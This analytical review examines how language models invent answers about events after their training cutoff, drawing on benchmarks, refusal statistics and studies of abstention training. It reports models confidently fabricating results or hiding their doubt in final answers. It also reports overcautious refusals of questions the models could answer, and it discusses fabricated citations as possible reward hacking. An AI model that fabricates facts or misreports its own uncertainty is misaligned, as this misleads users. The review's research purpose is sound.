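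They also don't show that the grading causes the guessing. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for evidence of such a cause in models at successive stages of training. He put 900 questions about law, medicine and science to twelve openly available models. Some questions had well-known sources, some had obscure ones and some had none. Overall, the rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after post-training. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained models but not in the base models. Asking only for a longer answer had a smaller effect, so length alone doesn't explain the increase.

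Contrary to another prediction Naboulsi made before collecting any data, fabrication did not rise most where it was most tempting. When he considers whether the models were exploiting the way people reward them, he concludes "possibly, but not proven", because models that simply obeyed users' requests for sources could produce the same figures. Likewise, a model asked "Who won?" could invent a name because post-training taught it to give users what they request. To separate obedience from a reward for guessing, researchers would have to change the reward during training, which Naboulsi did not do. His evidence about events after the cutoff is also indirect, because he replaced 45 court opinions from 2023 or later so that the models' cutoffs would not affect the results.

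### How a model learns to decline

Developers can train a model to decline by showing it pairs of replies to the same question, one that declines and one that invents an answer, and making the first more likely. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) describes how to write such pairs for an imaginary history with a cutoff of December 2035. Every question is about a made-up event that appears nowhere in the model's training. If the event is dated 2030 to 2035, the preferred reply is that the model has no record of it, and the reply may add a vague, clearly labeled guess. If the event is dated 2036 or later, the preferred reply is that it falls after the cutoff. The reply to avoid opens with a fabricated fact and reasons from it.

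A model could satisfy the second half of this recipe by checking only the year in the question. That shortcut would fail on "Who won the latest final?", which contains no year. It could also make the model decline to name the host of the 2028 Summer Olympics, although Los Angeles was chosen in 2017. The earlier events make the shortcut less effective, because the model can't tell from their dates that it lacks a record of them and has to respond to the missing record instead.

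*Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) trains models to reason from what was known at a chosen cutoff. A second model, the critic, receives each answer along with the event's true date. If the event came after the cutoff, the critic must mark any specific date as wrong. If it came on or before the cutoff, only the correct date counts as right, so "I don't know" would be marked wrong even for an event that rarely appeared in the model's training text. Training text becomes sparse well before a cutoff, so a model that learned this rule too well would keep answering questions about the last few months, despite having little information about them.

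Whether a model declines can also depend on how the user words the request. Pham and Cunningham (2024), in *Can Base ChatGPT be Used for Forecasting without Additional Optimization?*, report that ChatGPT refused to forecast inflation for 2022, which was beyond its cutoff, but gave monthly figures when they asked for a scene in which the head of the US central bank looked back on that year's inflation. The model had the same information both times, so lack of information alone does not explain the refusal.

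A more recent paper, *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026), reports a more encouraging result. It tested whether a model trained to decline questions about random future events had simply learned to decline questions in the future tense. The test included 48 answerable questions about the future and 54 unanswerable questions about the present. A model that followed only the tense would get all of these wrong. The trained model answered 95.8% of the first group and declined every question in the second, and a separately trained copy did at least as well. But the unanswerable questions often contained words such as "fair", "hidden" or "covered", as in puzzles about coins and cards, and the model may have learned to react to those. The result may therefore not extend to a question like "Who won the October final?", which contains no such word and is in the past tense, whereas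 the test compared only present and future.

### Whether invention is unavoidable

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) uses results from learning theory to argue that no language model can learn every computable function, so any model used as a general problem solver must sometimes be wrong. Kalai and colleagues replied in 2025 that a system that never hallucinates is easy to build. It would answer a fixed list of questions from a database, use a calculator for sums and say "I don't know" to everything else. They hold that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A system that always avoided errors would be badly calibrated as a predictor of text, because it would write "I don't know" far more often than people do. Match reports, for instance, almost never say that the writer doesn't know the score. This helps explain why the habit of declining has to come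 mainly from post-training.

Bowen Xu makes a related objection, that the 2024 proof allows only one correct output for each question and so counts "I don't know" as an error. He also describes a reply by Suzuki and colleagues, who show that enough good data and suitable algorithms can make hallucination arbitrarily rare. That remedy doesn't work for events after the cutoff, since no text from before June contains the October result, but a model can still decline to answer.

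Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the grading explanation altogether. They argue that a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, must always produce a next token. They say its probabilities reflect how common a pattern is, not whether a claim is true, and that better grading cannot change this. In their view, even "I don't know" is just more text that certain contexts make likely.

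A model has to learn when to write "I don't know". Having to produce a next token doesn't force it to invent an answer, because it can produce those words instead. It needs to do so in the contexts where it lacks information. Ackermann and Emanuilov think a model has no internal signal that it lacks information, but Kalai and colleagues cite earlier research that found signals inside models that help predict whether their answers are right. Such a signal can help a model decide when to decline even if it is imperfect.

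Ackermann and Emanuilov's solution is an outside program, the Licensing Oracle, which checks each claim against a store of facts and blocks any it can't confirm. They report that it eliminated false answers in their experiments. If the store ended in June, the program would block both "Harwick won" and "Dunmere won." It would need the October result to let the right answer through, and a web search could also supply that result.

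## Tests with dated news questions

The most direct way to measure how often models invent recent events is to ask them about many events with known dates and check the answers. Pęzik and colleagues did this in LLMLagBench, which they built to locate each model's knowledge cutoff. They estimated that gpt-oss-120b's knowledge ends ten months before the date OpenAI states. They also counted how often each model declined to answer. Together, the scores and refusals roughly indicate how often a model answered wrongly about events it knew little or nothing about.

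### How LLMLagBench works

The researchers collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and grouped those that covered the same story on the same day. The stories they selected had each appeared in ten outlets on average. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, drafted about 8,400 questions from the articles, and the researchers checked these by hand and kept 1,713. The articles came from eleven British and American news sites, and The Independent alone supplied more than a third of the questions.

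The researchers accepted only questions that nobody could have answered accurately before the news broke. They accepted one about who died in a shooting outside a New York hotel in December 2024. They rejected one about the date of Cinco de Mayo and one from April 2022 that asked which horse had won the previous year's Grand National.

Every model received the same prompt, with instructions to answer concisely without comments, not to speculate, and to write "I don't know" if it didn't know. DeepSeek-V3 then compared each answer with the correct one and gave it 0 points for no overlap, 1 for partial overlap or 2 for a full match. In a separate pass, it marked the replies in which a model declined to answer or evaded the question.

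To check this grader, two people scored the answers to 500 questions. The grader's agreement with them, measured by Cohen's kappa, was high, at 0.81 with one person and 0.83 with the other. Kappa is 0 if two graders agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. These figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers tuned one of the grader's settings to maximize this agreement. The researchers also don't report agreement separately for answers about events after the cutoff, where unusual replies are more likely.

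To find where a model's knowledge ends, the researchers put its scores in date order and ran a changepoint algorithm, which looks for dates at which the average shifts abruptly. If eight consecutive scores were 2, 2, 1, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0, their average would be 1, and the squared distances from it would add up to 6. Splitting the list in the middle would give two halves with averages of 1.75 and 0.25, and the squared distances from those would add up to 1.5, which improves the fit by 4.5. Each split carries a fixed penalty, and the algorithm would keep this one only if the penalty were less than 4.5. Without a penalty, it would report a drop wherever a few hard questions happened to fall together.

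### How often models answered anyway

The table shows how eight models responded to questions about events that happened after the last drop in their scores. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Model | Last drop | Declined | Mean score (0 to 2) | Wholly wrong answers, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | January 2024 | 13% | 0.14 | 73–80% |
| gpt-oss-20b | July 2023 | 28% | 0.12 | 60–66% |
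| gpt-oss-120b | September 2023 | 32% | 0.19 | 49–58% |
| Gemma 3 27B | May 2024 | 46% | 0.13 | 41–47% |
| Grok 4 | January 2025 | 77% | 0.04 | 19–21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | December 2024 | 95% | 0.05 | 0–2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2024 | 99% | below 0.01 | about 1% |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 99% | below 0.01 | about 1% |

The mean scores for gpt-oss-20b, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o are estimates from the monthly averages on Pęzik and colleagues' public leaderboard.

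Out of every 100 questions, gpt-oss-120b declined 32.2 and answered 67.8. Its mean score of 0.19 includes the questions it declined, so it earned 19 points per 100 questions. If refusals score 0, all 19 points came from answers. If every credited answer earned one point, 19 answers earned credit and the other 48.8 were wholly wrong. If every credited answer earned two points, 9.5 earned credit and 58.3 were wholly wrong. The model therefore gave wholly wrong answers to between 49% and 58% of all the questions, or between 72% and 86% of those it answered.

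More generally, if a model answers a share *A* of the questions and has a mean score of *m*, the share of wholly wrong answers lies between *A* − *m* and *A* − *m*/2. The lower limit holds even if the grader gave points to some refusals by mistake, because the answers would then have earned fewer points.

The model answered these questions even though its prompt included an instruction not to speculate and wording for declining. It gave its own cutoff as September 2021, and if it had acted on that date, it would have declined every one of them.

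For models that often decline to answer, the error rate depends heavily on whether it is calculated from the answers given or from all the questions asked. Between 83% and 91% of Grok 4's answers were wholly wrong, a higher share than for gpt-oss-120b. But Grok 4 answered so rarely that its wholly wrong answers made up only about a fifth of its responses to all the questions. A user who asks about a recent event is better off with Grok 4, although the answers it gives are no more trustworthy.

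A model can also have a low confabulation rate because it declines nearly everything. Ministral 8B, a small model from Mistral, declined 92% of the questions after its last drop, but it also declined 80% of the questions over the whole five years. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 28.7% of the questions even for events before February 2023. Grok 4 declined 6.5% of the questions before its first drop and 77% after its last, so it declined mainly where it lacked information. Judged on how selectively it declined, Grok 4 did better than its place in the table suggests.

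### How far to trust these figures

A model may still have some knowledge of events after the date at which its scores drop. For gpt-oss-120b, the questions after September 2023 include ten months that fall before its declared cutoff. Some wrong answers about those months may be garbled memories of training text rather than confabulations about post-cutoff events. Questions about events that have not happened yet avoid this problem because no training text can contain the answers.

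On the leaderboard, gpt-oss-120b averages 0.24 for 2024 and 0.11 for the first ten months of 2025, all of which came after the declared cutoff. The model's published refusal rate of 32.2% covers the whole period since September 2023. If it declined the same share of the 2025 questions, it gave a wholly wrong answer to at least 57% of them. However, it may have declined more often as the events became more recent.

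Guessing also affects the scores, and an old model's results give an idea of how much. GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose declared cutoff is September 2021, averaged 0.13 on events from 2025. It can't have known about them, so it must have received some credit on between 6.5% and 13% of the questions through lucky guesses or lenient grading. The average for gpt-oss-120b was no higher, at 0.11, so its correct answers about 2025 may also have been lucky guesses, which a count of wrong answers leaves out.

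The grader can also make mistakes in the model's favor. Pęzik and colleagues warn that it could give a high score to the false denial about George Foreman's death. They found occasional full marks after models' cutoffs and attributed them to such errors and to guesses. These errors matter little for locating a drop in scores, but they count false denials as correct answers. Even when the grader gives a false denial 0 points, the score doesn't distinguish it from an invented date.

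These problems make the percentages approximate, but they can't explain the gap between Gemma 3 4B, which attempted seven of every eight questions about events after its last drop, and GPT-4o, which attempted about one in a hundred.

### Model size and further training

Pęzik and colleagues conclude that smaller models are more prone to inventing recent events. The two Gemma models support this. They come from the same developer and have the same declared cutoff, but the 27-billion-parameter version declined 46% of the questions after its last drop and the 4-billion-parameter version only 13%. (Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts.)

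Other pairs of models show smaller differences, or none:

| Smaller model | Declined | Larger model | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 13% | Gemma 3 27B | 46% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 28% | gpt-oss-120b | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | Llama 3.1 70B | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 96% | GPT-4o | 99% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 97% | Claude 3 Opus | 96% |

Llama 3.1 8B declined far more often than gpt-oss-120b, which is fifteen times its size. How often a model declines therefore seems to depend more on the developer's choices in post-training than on size. But size does affect how much a model knows. Gemma 3 4B averaged 0.36 before its drop, compared with 1.11 for the larger Gemma in its best period. A small model that rarely declines will give many wrong answers about older events too.

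Results from three models made by the Chinese company DeepSeek also suggest that post-training matters. The models have nearly the same number of parameters, and their scores all fell for the last time in July 2024. Yet DeepSeek-V3 declined 93% of the later questions, DeepSeek-V3.1 declined 85%, and DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, declined 61%. The test wasn't designed to isolate the effect of reasoning, and the models differ in other ways, so reasoning may not explain R1's lower rate.

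Further training can apparently undo a model's caution. Mistral Small 3.2, a 24-billion-parameter model, declined nearly all the questions about 2025 and got all 15 it attempted wrong. PLLuM, a Polish model made by training Mistral Small on more text, behaved very differently. Of 252 questions about events after its cutoff, it got full marks on 7.9%, partial credit on 10.7% and no credit on 81.4%.

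Some of the zeros may be refusals, so the 81.4% is not a confabulation rate. But PLLuM earned some credit on 47 questions, so it attempted at least that many, more than three times as many as the original. It probably attempted many more, since most guesses at such questions fail. At most 28% of the answers gpt-oss-120b gave after its drop earned any credit. If PLLuM's success rate was no higher, it attempted at least 168 of the 252 questions and got at least 121 (48% of all the questions) wholly wrong.

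That estimate would be too high if the additional training text contained news from 2025, because PLLuM would then have known some of the answers. Pęzik and colleagues attribute the credit to guesses and grading errors, and Mistral Small's refusals to stronger training in following instructions. If they are right, a company that adapts a cautious model to its own language or business could end up with one that invents recent events. The company would not notice this from the scores alone. PLLuM's average is higher than Mistral Small's because correct guesses earn points and refusals do not.

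### TiEBe

A second large test shows how models respond when the prompt doesn't invite them to decline. For *TiEBe*, Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2025) took events from Wikipedia pages such as "2021 in China" and had GPT-4o write questions from the news articles those pages cite. The first version had 11,236 questions about events from 2015 to 2024, such as who won the Portuguese presidential election in January 2021.

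The researchers gave the questions to five models, all with cutoffs in 2023. Accuracy was about the same for events from 2015 to 2018 and from 2019 to 2022, but markedly lower for events from 2023 and 2024. A later version has over 23,000 question-and-answer pairs and covers 23 regions. Accuracy on that version also fell for events from 2023 to 2025, while refusals rose.

Lower accuracy doesn't measure how many answers the models invented, because the grader counted refusals as incorrect. Every reply is right, wrong or a refusal, so the share of wrong answers rises only if accuracy falls by more than refusals rise. For example, if accuracy fell by 40 percentage points and refusals rose by 25, wrong answers would rise by 15. The period from 2023 to 2025 also includes events from before some models' cutoffs, so the wrong answers would include ordinary errors as well as confabulated answers.

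The prompt asked the models to answer in the form "Answer: your answer". It didn't mention "I don't know" or discourage speculation. The rise in refusals therefore suggests that the models sometimes decline without being told they may. But the required format puts more pressure on them to answer than a question in an ordinary chat would.

Almeida and colleagues compared their automatic grader with a person on 200 answers, and the two disagreed on 11.5%. That much disagreement is tolerable for measuring a large fall in accuracy, but it would be far too much for measuring confabulation rates of 1% or 2%, like those of the most cautious models in LLMLagBench.

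*TiEBe* also shows that models' knowledge of events before the cutoff varies by country. In the first version, the five models averaged 61% on events in the United States, 40% on those in Brazil and 29% on those in France. Pęzik and colleagues chose widely reported stories from British and American news sites, so their test may miss gaps that users in other countries would find, even for events well before the cutoff.

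### Newer models

The models in the LLMLagBench paper date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since replaced most of them. The leaderboard adds some that came out in the second half of 2025. These are the average scores, out of 2, for events in certain months:

| Month of the event | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 1.46 | 1.79 | 1.32 |
| September 2024 | 0.51 | 1.83 | 1.40 |
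| December 2024 | 0.03 | 0.63 | 1.50 |
| March 2025 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| June 2025 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| September 2025 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The leaderboard lists declared cutoffs of September 2024 for GPT-5, January 2025 for Gemini 3 Pro and August 2025 for Claude Opus 4.5. All three models' scores fall substantially for events in the months leading up to these dates. Claude Opus 4.5 averages 0.21 on questions about events five months before its listed cutoff. A model that used its declared cutoff to decide whether to answer would therefore attempt many questions about months it has little information about.

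These scores can't show which models invented answers. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0 on events in March 2025, which could mean that it declined every question or that it got every one wrong. GPT-5 must have attempted some questions about June 2025, because a refusal earns no points, but its score doesn't show how many of the other questions it got wrong and how many it declined. Readers would need each model's refusal rate to tell these cases apart.

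*FinCutBench* (2026) separates refusals from wrong answers for newer models, though only on financial questions. It has 1,800 multiple-choice questions about January to September 2026. Five models each answered every question three times with four options and three times with "I don't know" added as a fifth. Without the fifth option, a model has to pick an answer even if it doesn't know, so a wrong answer shows only that it lacked the information. A wrong answer is a confident error if the model could have chosen "I don't know" instead.

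All five models had lower overall accuracy when they could decline, because the benchmark counts "I don't know" as incorrect. But the answers they did give were more accurate, so they were declining mostly where their guesses would have been poor. GPT-6 Astra tended to answer only a few questions.

*FinCutBench* defines overall accuracy as the share of questions answered multiplied by the accuracy of those answers. The confabulation rate follows in the same way, as the share answered multiplied by the share of answers that are wrong. A model that answered 10% of the questions and got 60% of those right would give a wrong answer to 4% of all questions. If it answered every question and got 30% right, the figure would be 70%. (These are invented numbers.)

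Some of the questions concern events before at least one model's cutoff. *FinCutBench* places the end of Qwen3.8-27B's financial knowledge in March 2026 and that of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5 in June 2026, so some answers about the early months of the year could come from knowledge. A single rate for all nine months would therefore understate how cautious a model has to be about the last of them.

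Developers' reports are another possible source of figures. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, lists honesty among the qualities it assesses. But a general honesty score doesn't measure how often a model confabulates about events after its cutoff, because a model might reliably admit that it doesn't know an obscure historical date and still invent last month's election result.

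### Finance and science

A single rate for all news hides differences between subjects and between questions on the same subject, since a winner is easier to guess than a score or a vote count. A new product's name may be predictable from the previous version's, while its price and release date are not. Pęzik and colleagues average all these kinds of question together. They also mention CutoffBench, which uses sports and financial data, but like their own test, it aims to locate the cutoff.

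Finance has the most detailed tests so far, partly because investors want to try out trading strategies on past prices. If a model already knows what happened to those prices, the strategy will look better than it is. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) uses 2,226 dated financial facts to examine whether one can find out what a model knows by asking it. One task tests whether a model can give the right answer, and two others ask whether it has the knowledge. The models include GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B.

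The test compares a model's accuracy on facts it claims to know with its accuracy on facts it says it doesn't know. If its claims are informative, it should be more accurate on the first group. The comparison is made within each period because a model could otherwise do well just by claiming to know everything before a certain year. The paper's findings on the models' self-knowledge are unfavorable, as its title indicates, so a model's claim to know about an event is weak evidence that it does.

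*HALLMARK* (2026) measures false denial in science. It tests models on detecting citations to papers that don't exist. A model that flags a real paper as fabricated is in effect denying that the paper was written. The benchmark compares how often this happened with real papers from 2021 to 2023 and with those from 2024 and 2025.

Every model in the original group wrongly flagged far more of the recent papers as fabricated. Models in the worst-affected group flagged at least 59% of the real papers, while Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 25%. A smaller test with 60 preprints from 2026 showed the same pattern. The models also caught more of the references that really were fabricated, but only because they flagged nearly everything. In a test without real papers, this would have looked like an improvement.

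Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 did not show the rise. Both models have cutoffs after August 2025, so most of the "recent" papers were not recent for them, and their results don't show that Anthropic had solved the problem. The results do support the idea that missing knowledge causes the false alarms. If papers from 2024 and 2025 were just harder to recognize as real, these two models should have struggled as well.

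The 59% can't be applied to ordinary questions about new research, because asking a model to look for fabricated references may itself lead the model to reject real ones. The result is still a reason for caution when using a model without search to check a bibliography, since the model is most likely to wrongly reject the newest references, which readers are also least likely to recognize.

### Dates are a poor guide to what a model knows

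Most of these tests divide questions by date and assume that a model can answer those about earlier events but not those about later ones. *FutureBench* (2026) checks this assumption for each question by asking it without the supplied passage before testing how the model uses the passage. It has 1,827 items about events from January 2020 to April 2024 and 1,802 about events from November 2024 to April 2026.

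This check identifies older events that the model never learned about and later ones that it can answer questions about anyway. It doesn't show whether a correct answer about a later event was a lucky guess or came from a small amount of recent text in post-training. Asking several differently worded questions about the same event would help, since a model that learned a match result in training should also be able to answer who scored and where the match took place.

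A refusal can also be misleading, because it may depend on a cutoff date the model has been given. In the OpenAI community forum thread *gpt-5.4 system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, a user reports that GPT-5.4 gave June 2024 as its cutoff, cited its system prompt as the source, and would not "state reliably" any later facts. Another user replies that the model could provide news up to June 2025 without searching the web. If both users are right, the model was refusing questions about a year of events it had some information about.

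These are two users' reports about one model, but they point to a weakness in using refusals as a measure. A model that follows a stated cutoff date will do well on a test if the date is early enough, but following it would not prevent confabulation if the date were too late. A listed cutoff could realistically be too late, since the monthly scores for Claude Opus 4.5 showed its knowledge thinning out months before its own. Researchers could test whether a model relies on the stated date by giving it several cutoff dates and checking whether its refusals move with them.

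### How the prompt affects the rate

The LLMLagBench prompt makes it unusually easy for a model to decline, because it tells the model not to speculate and supplies the exact words to use if it doesn't know. Chatbot users rarely include such instructions and are more likely to just ask "Who won the final?" Confabulated answers could therefore be more common in ordinary use than in the test, and the 1% for GPT-4o could be too low. The test used only one prompt, so it can't show how large the difference is.

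The prompt could also have the opposite effect. It asks for the answer alone, with no comments, so a model can't reply, "I have no result for this match, but Dunmere were the favorites." Some models that would have labeled their answer as a guess in conversation may have left out the label in the test. Others may have declined when they could have offered a useful forecast. To separate these effects, researchers would need to ask the same models the same questions with at least three prompts: one that encourages declining, one that asks for a best guess with a probability, and one that contains only the question.

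The test questions differ from what people usually ask. Each names a real event, which indicates that it happened, and often gives a date, which may be a sign that the event is recent. Users may instead ask about "the latest final" or "the new phone" without a date, or about an event that never took place. They may also reply "Are you sure?" to an answer, and a test that grades one answer to one question can't show whether the model would then withdraw its claim or add more invented details.

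The rates from these tests also apply only to a model that answers from memory. In a deployed chatbot, a web search or a system prompt that includes the current date can change the answer.

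## Tests with questions that have no answer yet

Nobody knows who will win the men's 100 meters at the 2040 Olympics, so a model that replies "nobody knows yet" is right. Thousands of people know who won last month's cup final, even if the model has no record of it, so replying that the winner "has not been decided yet" would be false. The model should reply that it has no information about the result, which a web search could probably find, unlike the 2040 winner.

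Questions about the far future are also easier to recognize. "Who will win in 2040?" uses the future tense and names a year well after any training text was written, while "Who won the final?" has neither cue. To avoid inventing a score, the model has to detect that it has no record of the match. It could therefore decline every question about 2040 and still confabulate about last month. It could also fail the other way, always mentioning its cutoff when asked about recent news but confidently naming the best stock of the next decade, because the web is full of such predictions.

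Questions about the future do spare researchers the work of estimating each model's cutoff.

### Early collections of unanswerable questions

*Knowledge of Knowledge* (Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues, 2023) introduced a dataset called Known-Unknown Questions. Crowd workers wrote 3,437 questions without a definite answer and explained why each had none. The researchers added 3,447 similar questions that have answers. Of the unanswerable questions, 659 are in the "future unknown" category, such as "What will be the top performing stock in 10 years?" The rest concern unsolved problems, matters of opinion, false assumptions, hypothetical scenarios and ambiguous wording.

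A program checked whether each reply resembled any of a list of phrases that express uncertainty. A stricter check misses more uncertain replies but raises fewer false alarms. The researchers reported the error rate at the setting where these two mistakes are equally common. Pure guessing would give 50%, while GPT-4 had an error rate of 25% and GPT-3.5 had 27%. For Meta's Llama 2, the chat versions ranged from 31% to 45% and the base models from 43% to 49%. The base models were close to guessing, which fits the view that models learn to decline mainly in post-training. Training the 13-billion-parameter chat model on the collection cut its error rate from 45% to 25%, though such training slightly lowered accuracy on answerable questions.

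These scores combine all six categories, so a model could have scored badly because of the questions about matters of opinion even if it did well on questions about the future. The scoring method is also lenient, since a reply that began "It is difficult to predict the future" and then named a winning stock as fact could pass.

In *Don't Just Say "I don't know"!*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained two small open models, Vicuna 7B and LLaMA-2 7B, to explain why a question has no answer. Each model wrote its own training data. For the category the paper calls "futuristic", the model saw five example pairs and then rewrote 824 answerable questions as unanswerable ones. It wrote a reply explaining the problem with each new question, discarded rewrites that were too close to the original, and was trained on the rest. After up to three rounds, the models were substantially better at detecting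 futuristic, incomplete, incorrect and ambiguous questions. The two test sets each had 80 futuristic questions.

Deng and colleagues count a question as "known" if it has a definite answer, even one that "a specific model may not know". A question about who won last month's final is therefore known, and their training isn't designed to help with it. The training might do harm if a model learned to explain that the result is still open when the match is over.

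### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 sets of questions, including Known-Unknown Questions, and tests 20 models from 2024 and early 2025. More than 35,000 of the questions are unanswerable. The main measure is abstention recall, the share of these questions on which a model abstains.

Another language model judged the replies. It agreed with human labels 88% of the time but missed 17% of the real abstentions. Its instructions define abstention broadly enough to include an approximate answer with a note about the knowledge cutoff, if the question's answer changes over time. Labeled speculation therefore counts as abstention, as it should in a study of confabulation, but a reply that mentions the cutoff and then invents a score might count too.

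Models did best on Known Unknowns, a small set of questions that nobody can answer, on matters such as future events and unsolved problems. Their recall on it was nearly perfect. When asked which country will host the 2050 Olympics, Qwen 2.5 32B correctly replied that the host "has not been determined yet". But recall was close to zero on medical questions from which the researchers had removed all the information about the patient. Models seem to recognize that the future is unknowable much more easily than they notice that a question is missing information.

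Kirichenko and colleagues also report that reasoning training lowered abstention by 24% on average. They compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from:

| Original model | Recall | Reasoning version | Recall | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.66 | DeepSeek R1 Distill | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.71 | s1.1 | 0.43 | 0.28 |

The two falls average 0.24, so the 24% figure means 24 percentage points. Relative to their starting rates, the models abstained 30% and 39% less often.

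This average can't be applied directly to questions about the future, because it covers all 20 sets, including many mathematics problems with missing information. Some kinds of reasoning training also had smaller effects. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had a recall of 0.66, close to GPT-4o's 0.69. In the Tülu 3 models, the last step of post-training, which rewards correct answers to problems that a program can check, lowered recall only from 0.67 to 0.66 in the larger model and from 0.53 to 0.51 in the smaller one.

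The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working on a problem but left it out of the final answer. In one example, s1.1 was given a question about a sliding ladder that didn't state the ladder's length. Its reasoning mentioned the missing length and tried several values, none of which worked. It then chose one of the multiple-choice answers without indicating that it was a guess.

A system prompt gave a cutoff of December 2023 and included instructions to answer "I don't know" when there was too little evidence. With this prompt, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often, without a significant increase in needless abstentions. Model size made almost no difference. Recall was 0.66 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, 0.64 for the 70-billion version and 0.68 for the 405-billion version.

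### Answers that changed after the cutoff

AbstentionBench tests models on newer facts with FreshQA, a regularly updated set of questions about current affairs and other changing facts. Kirichenko and colleagues compared the versions of October 28 and December 18, 2024. They expected every model to abstain if the correct answer had changed between those dates, and treated the other questions as answerable.

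Suppose a country got a new president in November 2024. The two versions would name different people, so a model should abstain when asked who the president is. If the new president had instead taken office in May 2024, both versions would name the same person and the question would count as answerable. GPT-4o, whose knowledge ended around October 2023, could not have known about either change, but if it declined to answer in the May case, the test would count that as a needless abstention.

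A model can also fail a FreshQA question without confabulating, since naming the previous president is only an outdated answer. But some failures are invented. When asked which incumbent president had most recently lost a bid for re-election, OLMo 7B named "President Hillary Clinton" and gave 2016 as the year she ran for re-election.

On FreshQA, models that answered more questions correctly tended to abstain less often when they should have. This may be because a model that abstains less overall gets more of the answerable questions right but also answers more of the unanswerable ones.

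For Llama 3.1 8B, Kirichenko and colleagues report an average recall of 0.95 on the group of questions with possibly outdated answers, which includes FreshQA, and 0.79 on questions with unknown answers. The second group also includes requests that a text-only model can't carry out, such as translating an audio file, so its lower average doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that questions about the future are easier. The 0.95 is also unstable. On a smaller version of the benchmark, with 100 questions from each set, the same model scored only 0.74 on possibly outdated answers, while its scores on most other groups changed little.

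### Questions that only the model cannot answer

*Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used more than 3,500 questions to test whether a model can identify why it is abstaining, which AbstentionBench doesn't test. The model had to give an answer, write "Data Uncertain" if the question had no single objective answer, or write "Model Uncertain" if an answer existed but the model didn't know it. The distinction matters because a model that lacks a fact should search for it, while a model given an ambiguous question should ask the user what they mean.

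For the knowledge part of the test, the researchers took unanswerable questions from an older set called SelfAware. Kirichenko and colleagues left that set out of AbstentionBench but expected it to give similar results to Known-Unknown Questions. The answerable questions were hard and usually required a web search or a database, which the models didn't have. "Model Uncertain" became the right label for one of these questions for a given model only after that model failed to answer it correctly.

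Each label has its own score, which combines how often the model used it where it belonged with how often it used it wrongly. Let *r* be the share of its own failures that a model labeled "Model Uncertain", and *f* the share of unanswerable questions to which it wrongly gave that label. The score is then

2*r* / (1 + *r* + *f*).

A score of 4% therefore means that *r* is about 2% if *f* is zero, and slightly more if *f* is higher. The score for "Data Uncertain" limits *f*, because a model can't give both labels to the same question. The last column of the table shows the range for *r* based on these limits.

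| Model | "Data Uncertain" score | "Model Uncertain" score | Failures labeled "Model Uncertain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 67% | 51–72% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 67% | 50–68% |
| GPT-5 mini | 70% | 49% | 32–47% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72% | 49% | 32–46% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72% | 29% | 17–24% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70% | 4% | 2–3% |

All six models were about equally good at recognizing questions that nobody can answer, but they differed widely in admitting that an answer existed and they didn't have it. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash did worse than the older GPT-4o on both scores. Unadmitted failures include both wrong answers and questions that the model wrongly called unanswerable, so the last column isn't a confabulation rate.

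One question was which joke someone had removed from Wikipedia's page on dragons on a leap day before 2008. The page's editing history contains the answer, but models that lacked the answer often called the question vague or unverifiable. This mistake resembles a false denial about a recent event, because in both cases the model makes a false claim about the world when it only lacks information.

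Ren and colleagues tested 18 models, counting a model run both with and without a "thinking" mode as two. On mathematics, thinking could severely reduce self-knowledge. The largest Qwen3 model's "Model Uncertain" score was 85% in the ordinary version and 0% in the thinking version. The researchers suggest that training on solvable problems leads models to treat problems as solvable, so that they attribute failures to the question. On knowledge questions, which are more like questions about news, the effect varied by model. Thinking raised the score from 4% to 36% for Qwen3-8B and from 55% to 65% for Qwen3-32B, but lowered it from 53% to 41% for the largest model.

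Ren and colleagues also changed the rewards used to train a small Qwen3 model. They gave it 5,000 mathematics problems, some rewritten to be too hard and others to lack necessary information. A correct answer or label earned 1 point, "Model Uncertain" on a solvable problem earned 0, and any other response lost 1 point. On knowledge questions, the model's "Model Uncertain" score rose from 8% to 21%, whereas ordinary training on answerable problems alone lowered it to 2%. Accuracy rose from 6% to 7% in both cases.

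Both versions started from the same model, so comparing them gives more direct evidence that training can encourage guessing than comparing finished models would. But the versions differed in their training problems as well as their reward, so the comparison doesn't isolate the reward's effect. Even the improved model's answers rarely indicated that it lacked a fact.

### An invented future

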